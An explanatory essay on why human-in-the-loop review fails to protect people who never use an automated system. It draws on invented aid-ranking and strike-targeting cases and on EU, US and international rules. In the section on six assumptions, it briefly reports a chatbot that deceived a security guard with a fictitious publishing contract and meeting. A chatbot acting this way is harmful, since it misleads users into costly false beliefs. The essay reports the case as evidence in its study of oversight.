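# The limits of human-in-the-loop oversight for people who never interact with the system

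## Who is in the loop, and who is affected without being in it?

Human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to review or approve each output of an automated system before it takes effect. Hospitals, welfare offices, aid agencies and armies rely on it when software contributes to decisions that can seriously hurt someone. For example, a radiologist confirms what an image-reading program has flagged, or a commander authorises an attack that software has proposed. The people affected by these decisions are often outside the loop. Households that software ranks for aid, and people in or around buildings that it proposes as targets, do not operate the software and may not know that it exists.

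In one invented case, an aid agency has money for 10,000 of the 40,000 households in a district hit by drought. Software estimates how poor each household is from mobile phone records and satellite images of roofs, then ranks them all. The only number on file for one family belongs to a cousin who runs a shop in town, so the software overestimates the family's wealth and ranks it 13,200th. The family gets nothing, and nobody has told it about the ranking.

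An army uses software that combines phone locations, intercepted messages and drone images to nominate buildings as military targets. The software nominates a warehouse because phones once linked to fighters are there every day. The phones changed hands months ago and now belong to the men who load the trucks. An officer approves the strike on the warehouse, which adjoins a house where a family of five lives.

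The agency's software is an eligibility system, which scores or ranks people to decide who receives, keeps or loses a benefit, a service or aid. The army's is a targeting system, which nominates people, buildings or objects for military attack. (Aid workers also use "targeting" to mean choosing recipients, which is separate from the military sense.) Wrongly leaving the drought-stricken family off the list is an exclusion error, and wrongly nominating the warehouse is an inclusion error.

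### From data to action

In both cases the output goes through five stages.

| Stage | Aid list | Strike list | Who is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The agency obtains phone records and roof images | The army collects phone locations, messages and drone images | Data staff |
| Score | Software estimates each household's poverty | Software estimates how likely each building is to be in military use | Usually nobody |
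| List | The 10,000 poorest by score go on the list | Buildings above a threshold go on the list | Managers who set the cut-off |
| Human review | A programme officer reads the list and signs it | An officer reads the file on the warehouse and approves the strike | The reviewer |
| Action | The agency sends money to 10,000 phones | An aircraft bombs the warehouse | The families |

The reviewer is the person whose approval or veto is meant to provide oversight, such as a caseworker, an analyst or a commander. The reviewer never meets the drought-stricken family or the family beside the warehouse. At the data stage, the first family appears only as someone else's phone number, and the second does not appear at all.

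A system's interaction layer is the set of screens, notices and procedures through which people encounter the system and can respond to it. Here, that layer reaches only the reviewer. This matters for contestation, the ability of an affected person, or someone acting for them, to challenge an output and have it changed. The aid family might notice that its neighbours have money and ask why, but it would still have to find out that a list existed and then find someone who could change it.

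### In the loop and on the loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a feedback circuit in which a controller measures a result, compares it with a goal and adjusts. A pilot or plant operator who reads the instruments and moves the controls completes the circuit. Baumer and Brubaker, in *Post-Userism*, similarly describe the typical user in early research on computer design as one part of an information-processing loop, usually a single person at a single terminal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point to decades of work on related problems in aviation, nuclear power, industrial production and autonomous weapons. Military usage added the term "human *on* the loop" for a person who watches a system that acts by default and can step in, as when a missile-defence battery fires unless its operator stops it.

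Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that the two terms have an especially long history in the weapons debate, where the difference bears on whether a use of force is lawful. They also think the spatial metaphor hides more than it reveals. At level 5 of an influential engineering scale of automation, published in 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves". At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. On the scale this is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role has changed in kind. At level 5 the person is a necessary step, without which the process yields no decision. At level 6 the process runs by itself, and the person stands outside it but can stop it or change what comes out. They call the first role "constitutive" and the second "corrective".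 If the person goes home early, decisions wait until morning in the first case but still go out in the second.

A person can be in the loop without being an overseer. Suppose the programme officer has one afternoon to review 10,000 names and no field reports. The money cannot move without her signature, so she is in the loop. But Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. An officer who clicks "approve" because the list is due by five does not meet that definition. She may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it.

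Baum and Laux also say that oversight is by definition external to the main decision chain. This is partly a choice of words, since an officer who reads every file and refuses the bad ones is correcting errors whether or not a diagram places her in that chain. They allow for this by letting one person be both a decision-maker and an overseer, but warn that the combination is awkward because the person who keeps the process moving must also be the one to halt it. They suggest adding a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation and designing the system to show where the officer's judgement differs from independent benchmarks.

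They also ask whether the human could have formed the same judgement by other means. If the officer reviewing the warehouse knows it only from the targeting system's map and labels, he is looking at the same material again. He lacks independent evidence, which is information about a case that does not come from the data the system used, such as a report from someone who has recently been inside the warehouse.

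The distinction between gate and switch matters for people whom a list leaves out. The 10,000 payments need the programme officer's signature, but the 30,000 non-payments do not, so the family at rank 13,200 gets nothing even if she refuses to sign. As a gate, she can block a wrong payment. To help that family, she has to act as a corrector, which means suspecting the ranking, looking below the line and sending the list back. A rule that requires only her approval does not require her to do any of this. In the warehouse case, by contrast, refusing approval would have been enough to save the family next door.

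Baum and Laux distinguish intervention while a decision is pending from periodic review, which changes only later decisions, and from limits that people set in advance. If an audit in March finds the cousin's phone number, the agency can still pay the family late, but an audit of the strike can only help other people. Periodic audits and advance limits can both be part of institutional oversight, which means checking whether and how an organisation uses a system rather than reviewing single outputs.

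### People affected without using anything

An affected non-user is someone whose life the system's output changes but who never operates, queries or sees the system. Researchers have several names for roughly this position. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "indirect stakeholders", citing work from 1996. The most pointed term is "usee", from Eric Baumer's paper *Usees* (2015).

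In *Monitoring Pets, Deterring Intruders, and Casually Spying on Neighbors*, Tan, Wong and colleagues (2022) apply Baumer's word to people who are recorded by a home camera without their awareness or consent. They interviewed 14 camera owners in the United States. One owner watched footage of her nanny and then indirectly raised what she had seen, without revealing that she had been watching. The nanny had to deal with the complaint but could not know where it came from.

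*Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy* (Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2022) further distinguishes bystanders, such as a passer-by whom a camera catches by accident, from surveilled subjects, or usees, such as a nanny or guest whom the camera's owner deliberately watches. The drought-stricken family is a usee, since the agency set out to measure it, while the family beside the warehouse is closer to a bystander. Both are affected non-users, but they need different remedies. A right to inspect and correct one's own record could help the drought-stricken family, if it knew to ask, but not the family beside the warehouse, which has no record to correct.

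Designers often try to deal with outsiders by turning them into users. Baumer and Brubaker give the example of a person who appears in someone else's photograph on social media. She has to open an account to remove the tag or ask for the picture to come down. Similarly, a household without a phone can't use an objection form inside an app.

In *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*, Pierluigi, de France and Weiss make a related distinction between "pop facing" systems, which interact directly with the population, and "back-office" systems, which process information out of sight. Chatbots that answer refugees' questions are pop facing. Software that transcribes, translates and sorts their messages is back-office, as are tools that set priorities among needs. Both kinds can affect the same person. A refugee who records a voice message is using a system, but she does not see the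 category that other software assigns to her message or its place in someone's queue.

Counts of how often AI systems harm non-users are rough. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted publicly reported incidents by victim and found that most harmed people or groups who had not directly or intentionally interacted with the system. Because the data covers only publicized incidents involving generative AI, it can't be used to estimate how often aid lists or strike lists harm non-users. In the survey reported in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), around 30% of participants expected their system to affect non-users, and 11% reported involving such people in development.

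### Four degrees of distance

How close a person is to a system affects what she can notice and whom she can ask. The people who use it themselves are closest. For example, Solidarités International, a French aid organisation, runs a chatbot in Lebanon that guides people through messages its staff wrote in advance. A user who gets a useless answer can see that and try again.

Some people never use the system but meet an official who does. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that graded suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, to inform officers' decisions about custody or rehabilitation. Suspects did not use the tool themselves, but each was known to an officer who could in principle listen to them. That officer worked for the police, unlike the helpers Baumer and Brubaker describe in two poor neighbourhoods of Bangalore, who operated a device on behalf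 of people who could not read and had asked for their help.

Other people are further from the system and only receive its result. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The students had no contact with the algorithm or with anyone running it, but they had a grade and a teacher's prediction to compare it with.

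People who are never told about the system are furthest from it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may not know they are subject to automated decisions. Baumer and Brubaker give an everyday example. Web searches for stereotypically African-American names were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at an arrest record, and employers search for applicants' names. An applicant who hears nothing back has no reason to suspect an advertisement. Both invented families are in this position, although the one beside the warehouse may later learn of a strike list from the news.

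### What the reviewer is there to do

Organisations use human review for two purposes. One is to correct errors before they do damage. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as one of three ways oversight can reduce harm, along with taking over when the system fails and combining human and machine judgement so that the pair does better than either alone. The other purpose is to provide someone who answers for the outcome, since a machine, as Pierluigi and colleagues put it, "does not take responsibility for anything".

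The person who answers for a decision may not be able to protect the people it affects. The programme officer's name is on the list, so the agency can say who approved it, but she had no means of finding the family at rank 13,200. Gaube and colleagues think the most serious failure of badly designed oversight is that it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the ability to do so. The EDPS also says that an organisation should not add a human to deflect accountability for what its system does.

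The officer who reviewed and approved the strike answers to his superiors and may also answer to a court, depending on the law. The family in the house beside the warehouse does not know his name, and he may be unaware that anyone lived there.

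## What do current rules ask of the human reviewer?

Different rules govern the two invented cases. In the European Union, decisions like the aid list fall mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. In US federal agencies, they fall mainly under a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The strike list falls mainly under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, and the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. All five give a human some part in the decision, but they differ in what that person must do and whether the people affected can do anything themselves.

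| Rule | What the human must be able to do | Who can object or stop it | Where the affected non-user appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Genuinely influence the decision | The person whom the decision concerns | As the holder of the right |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system, resist over-reliance, override or stop it | The overseer whom the deployer appoints | As someone the deployer must inform |
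| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversee the system and step in, with suitable training | Agency staff, and affected people on appeal | As someone who may appeal |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Those who plan or decide on the attack | As a civilian, with a warning if circumstances permit |
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders, operators and senior officials | As a "non-target" in the review of some weapons |

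### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still state their case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

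Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human review can take a decision outside it. If the programme officer properly assesses the aid list before signing it, the family at rank 13,200 loses its specific right to human intervention, because a human has already intervened. It keeps its general rights under the GDPR, such as the right to see and correct its data. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that tried to stop organisations from exploiting this. Under these, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who has one afternoon to review 10,000 names would probably not meet these requirements.

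The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

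The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

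Applied to aid, this reasoning shifts attention from the officer's signature to the software's scoring of households, which usually happens with nobody present. Suppose the agency buys its poverty scores from a contractor and pays the 10,000 poorest households. The contractor's scoring could then be the decision for the purposes of Article 22, even though an officer signs the list afterwards. But how strongly an organisation has to rely on a score is a question of fact that courts will have to settle case by case. The judgment also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less clear how it applies when an agency does its own scoring.

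Of the five rules, Article 22 gives the affected person the most direct standing. It can also protect people outside Europe, since an aid organisation based in Paris has to follow the GDPR when it handles data about households in a drought district elsewhere. But a family can only use the right if it knows there is a decision to contest. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about such automated decisions, even when the data came from someone else, unless telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. An agency with 40,000 records from a phone company might well try to rely on that exemption.

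### The trained overseer

The AI Act deals mainly with the reviewer. Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

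Article 26 puts further duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and some of those people have a right to an explanation.

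The list includes software that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Ranking people by estimated wealth would normally count as profiling. A claimant of housing benefit in an EU city would therefore be covered. The drought-stricken family might not be, because a charity that spends its own money is not acting for a public authority.

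Even where the Act applies, the power to reverse an output does not require the overseer to review cases below the cut-off. The duty on input data is more relevant to the problem of the cousin's phone number, but data can be representative of a district as a whole and still be wrong about one household in it.

Under the original Act, the duties for listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moved the latest date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. The Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems they already had in use. A benefits office could therefore run a system for years after the Act became law without having to meet these duties.

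The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the warehouse software, even if the army that runs it belongs to an EU member state.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent for civil agencies is M-25-21, a memo that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The practices include impact assessments, training for operators, human oversight suited to the use and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal for people harmed by a decision.

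An appeal does little to help a household that never applied and so was never refused. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, while states run much of the American benefits system, including the day-to-day administration of food assistance and Medicaid.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful and not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to nearby civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must call off the attack. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states.

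In effect, the law requires the officer to look for independent evidence when he can get it, not just approve the target. If he has read the targeting system's file on the warehouse, he has still not done everything feasible if a drone could watch who goes in and out for another hour, or if an informant could tell him who works there. States generally read "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account. An army that allows ten minutes per target can therefore make fewer feasible checks than one that allows a day, and the Protocol sets no minimum time.

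Article 57 requires the officer to weigh the harm he expects the family next door to suffer. It also requires the attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning might allow the family to leave, but it gives them no way to point out that the men in the warehouse only load trucks, and nobody has to hear from them before the strike.

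### Does the US directive cover software that only nominates targets?

Directive 3000.09, an internal policy rather than a statute, requires the US Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the setting.

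A standard that varies with the circumstances makes some sense, because an operator defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has seconds, while an officer deciding whether to strike a warehouse may have days. But it also makes it hard to show, after a bad strike, that the officer used too little judgement.

The directive's more specific requirements concern the machine. Its screens must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and make clear how to switch functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit its technologies and data sources. A system could meet all these requirements without the officer knowing who works in the warehouse.

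The directive's account of failure has a similar gap. The directive aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The officer intended to hit the warehouse but was wrong about what it was, so his strike would count as unintended only if the damage, for instance to the house next door, exceeded what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed. The directive addresses people like the family most directly in the review of new autonomous weapons, where senior officials must verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets".

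It is doubtful whether the directive covers the warehouse software. It excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". It refers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined as a weapon or weapons together with the equipment, personnel and other things needed to make them self-sufficient. Software that runs on an analyst's computer and sends a list of buildings to an officer does not obviously belong to any particular weapon, since the aircraft that bombs the warehouse could have got the coordinates from another source.

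The Department of Defense directive arguably covers software that nominates targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise those already selected, provided that an operator decides what to engage. This is close to what nominating software does. However, the definition begins with the words "weapon system", so these functions count only if they are part of one. The same program would fall under the directive if it were built into an armed drone, but probably not if it ran on a separate server.

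Outside commentators also find the boundary unclear. Just Security cannot place AI systems that propose courses of action to commanders within the Pentagon's categories. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes that people still take "autonomous weapon" to mean the drone or munition. It argues that the definition should also cover the software that commands them, because the choice of target increasingly happens there.

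This would change less than it seems for the family beside the warehouse. CSIS's proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but here an officer approves the strike. If the software came under the directive at all, it would most likely count as semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous systems must be tested and their operators trained, but they are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons must pass before formal development and again before fielding. The officer's approval puts the software in a category with lighter checks, much as the programme officer's review can take the aid list outside Article 22.

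### The overdue revision and the defence bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's overall policy of speeding up the adoption of AI.

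Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Civilians in a war zone appear only in its statement of purpose, in the phrase "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The White House also ordered a separate policy for AI in national security systems, which is to follow M-25-21 as far as appropriate. The memorandum expressly creates no right to enforce it against the government.

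The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it uses the existing directive and which weapons have gone through review.

The lawmaker in that headline was Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent "targeting recommendations" by AI from leading to friendly fire against American troops. He asked a narrower question about safeguards for civilians, which mentioned autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not recommendations, and covered only civilians in "host" nations, meaning countries that accommodate US forces.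 But he also asked what capacity the department had to limit and respond to civilian harm from both weapons and decision-support software.

Congress has also considered putting some of these requirements into law. The draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up in June, would repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for a provision to that effect (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

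The committee's draft tries to make these phrases more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, which could cover software that nominates targets, whether or not it counts as a weapon system.

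But NOTUS also notes that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve. The features Liang lists would let the officer halt the targeting system at any moment, but would not require him to learn anything about the warehouse beyond what the system had shown him. The records might be more useful, since an investigator could use them to trace the strike back to phones that had changed hands.

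The House's version was less detailed and left more for the Pentagon to decide. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills, so the June wording may not become law.

### The pattern across 41 policies

Many governments have adopted rules that rely on a human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. They include laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child protection. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

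Green sorted the documents by how strict they are. Twenty of the 41, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the system's output. The strictest documents call for human input to be "meaningful". For example, Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

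Green finds two flaws in these policies. One is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Legislators rarely cited evidence that human oversight protects anyone, and when policy documents did refer to research on how people work with algorithms, it was usually to express doubts, especially about over-reliance. Green was writing while the AI Act was still a proposal. The final Act addresses over-reliance by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias without being able to resist it, and Article 14 does not require deployers to show that their overseers catch errors.

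The other flaw is that, if review does not work, a rule that permits an algorithm as long as someone reviews its output gives agencies a false sense of security. They can adopt a tool they would otherwise have had to defend on its merits, and the caseworker who signed off is blamed for its mistakes. Green would have agencies justify the algorithm itself, and produce evidence that the oversight works, before using either. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

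Green's survey concerns civil government, but his worry about false security also applies to the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Yet when NOTUS asked about the directive's revision, a defence official replied that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The same official said responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

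## What does the principle assume about the contact between people and the system?

Rules on human review specify the reviewer's powers and training, but they take for granted a good deal of contact between the system, the reviewer and the people affected. They make six assumptions: errors are visible during review; the reviewer has independent evidence; the reviewer has the time and authority to refuse; the affected person can notice and object; mistakes produce feedback; and someone has to answer for the outcome.

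Tests of good oversight tend to cover only the reviewer's side of this contact. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A programme officer could meet all four and still never hear from the family ranked 13,200th.

Five cases show how the assumptions weaken as people get further from the system. The closest is a chatbot user. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place in his town where an agent would meet him to sign it, but no agent came. The next case is a patient whose radiologist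 uses software to help read a scan. The third is a loan applicant, like the woman a lender refused after seeing her SCHUFA score. The last two are the drought-stricken family, which the aid agency screened using existing records, and the family beside the warehouse.

### The six assumptions

**The principle assumes that errors show at the point of review.** Someone who asks a chatbot for a train timetable and gets one for buses can see the problem. The guard discovered the error in his case by going to the meeting place, though it took him months. Even people at the screen lose track of what is happening when they seldom have to step in, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports of programmers who review code written by software. On the aid list, a wrong rank looks exactly like a right one, and the officer reads only the 10,000 names above the line. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop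 Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes a similar problem on social networks, where software selects the suspicious posts that go to human moderators, so their review cannot make up for the posts that the software misses.

**The reviewer has independent evidence.** A radiologist can compare the software's reading with earlier scans and with what the patient says about her symptoms. Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, suggests that reviewers check the system's recommendation or interact directly with the person whose data it processes. To get such evidence, the programme officer would have to send someone to the district. Agencies screen households from existing records partly because visits are slow and expensive. Skipping the visits saves money, but it also leaves the officer without the evidence needed to check the software. The EDPS recommends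 that a welfare system hand a case to a human when, for example, income records conflict with what a claimant declared. The cousin's phone number would not trigger this, because the family has not declared anything that it could contradict.

**The principle assumes that the reviewer has the time and authority to refuse.** A chatbot user can ignore a bad answer, and a radiologist can normally overrule the software. The programme officer, with 10,000 names to review in a four-hour afternoon, has about a second and a half for each. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes documented military cases in which officers approved a system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. An official may also find her formal authority hard to use, because she has to explain herself if she overrides the system and it turns out to have been right. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making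 (ADM)* (2026) therefore proposes a maximum workload per shift and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Distance also makes the pressure on the reviewer one-sided, because managers complain when a list is late, while the families who would gain from a slower review are not there to ask for one.

The principle assumes that the affected person can notice a decision and object to it. The loan applicant knows that she applied and that the lender refused. If the refusal was solely automated, the UK's version of Article 22 lets her contest it, as LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains, although a 2025 act relaxes the rules. The drought-stricken family never applied for anything, so it is hard for them to tell whether they were left off a list or no list exists. The family beside the warehouse may first learn of the decision when the bomb lands. *From Language Models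 to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if a system consults a person only after an irreversible act, this is notification and not control.

**The principle assumes that mistakes produce feedback.** Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that decision systems lack the return path of a control engineer's loop because their outcomes do not routinely flow back to the sources of the data. Where feedback does exist, it often depends on the affected person being present. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who said they were in pain. A lender learns which borrowers default but not which of the people it turned away would have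 repaid, and the aid agency gets no feedback from payments it never made.

**Someone has to answer for the outcome.** The guard printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation. A patient knows which hospital to complain to, and the loan applicant at least knows the lender's name. The drought-stricken family, however, would have to find out which agency made the list, and perhaps which contractor produced the scores. The officer who approved the strike answers to people the second family will never meet.

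| Assumption | Chatbot user | Radiologist's patient | Loan applicant | Household screened from records | Resident near a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors show at review | Often, sometimes late | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Independent evidence | Yes, if the user checks | Yes | Sometimes | Only with a field visit | Only if the army looks again |
| Time and authority to refuse | Yes | Usually | Authority yes, time varies | Can block payments, but has little time | Authority yes, time varies |
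| Affected person can notice and object | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a refusal | Rarely | Not before the strike |
| Mistakes return as feedback | Yes, to the user | Often | For loans granted, not for refusals | Hardly ever for those left out | Sometimes, too late |
| Someone has to answer | The company | The hospital and radiologist | The lender or scoring company | The agency, if the family can find it | The officer, to superiors or a court |

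The reviewer's authority and somebody's formal responsibility persist furthest to the right in the table. An organisation can create both by issuing an instruction, but contact with the two families takes fieldwork, time and money, and may be impossible in a war.

### Whose reasons does the system follow?

The most influential philosophical account of human control does not require a person at the point of decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin with the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments endorsed "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

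Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. For instance, a method for detecting children at a target must report them if, and only if, they are there. The paper's example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

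Both hypothetical systems fail this test. When the phones in the warehouse passed from fighters to loaders, the building stayed on the list, so the software was tracking the phones rather than the fighters. If the cousin's shop went bankrupt, the family's estimated wealth would fall even if the family itself was no poorer.

It is harder to say whose reasons the system should track, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify only that they must be human. They mention designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as candidates besides the operator. They accept that a weapon is under meaningful human control even if a commander knows it cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in a deliberate, unlawful attack, because it does what she wants and she is plainly culpable. An army could therefore satisfy both conditions while giving no weight to the family beside the warehouse.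 The two philosophers say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

Still, their definition covers only reasons that are "relevant in the circumstances", and deciding which are relevant is a moral judgement. For self-driving cars, the relevant reasons include traffic law and some unwritten conventions that reflect the interests of other road users. By the same logic, the reasons that a targeting system has to track could include the legal protection of civilians.

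Later papers differ on whose will or reasons matter. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) looks for the will of "designers, legislators, or decision-makers" behind the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) instead describes tracking as following the justified reasons or expectations of the people affected. But the application it cites is a set of interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) likewise studies whether drivers experience control. What the car does affects people crossing the road as well as drivers.

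The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raises a problem for requiring systems to track the reasons of everyone affected, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Some moral reasons apply to everybody. If a system tracks those, we cannot tell from its behaviour whose reasons it is following, so tracking cannot identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the system should track the reasons that belong to the role of the principal, the person who delegates the task.

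Baum and colleagues' main example is a research leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence. Each decision to decline a meeting is defensible, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. This counts as a failure because her role commits her to mentoring them. The students don't use the agent but are affected by it, and their protection depends on whether she has that commitment and inspects the pattern. However, Baum and colleagues want others to be able to challenge her instructions, and affected people to contribute when she reviews the results.

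This answer works better for the two families than it may first appear. A programme officer's role commits her to helping the poorest households, and the law commits the strike officer to sparing civilians, so both families' interests are already among the principal's reasons. But the officers' roles cannot give them the information that a phone number belongs to a cousin or that the men in the warehouse load trucks.

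Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, and commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies both tests to Indian ration shops that used the Aadhaar identity system. It finds that the system did not track the constitutional commitment to food, and that no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when the system denied someone rations.

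### How much does the machine ask the human?

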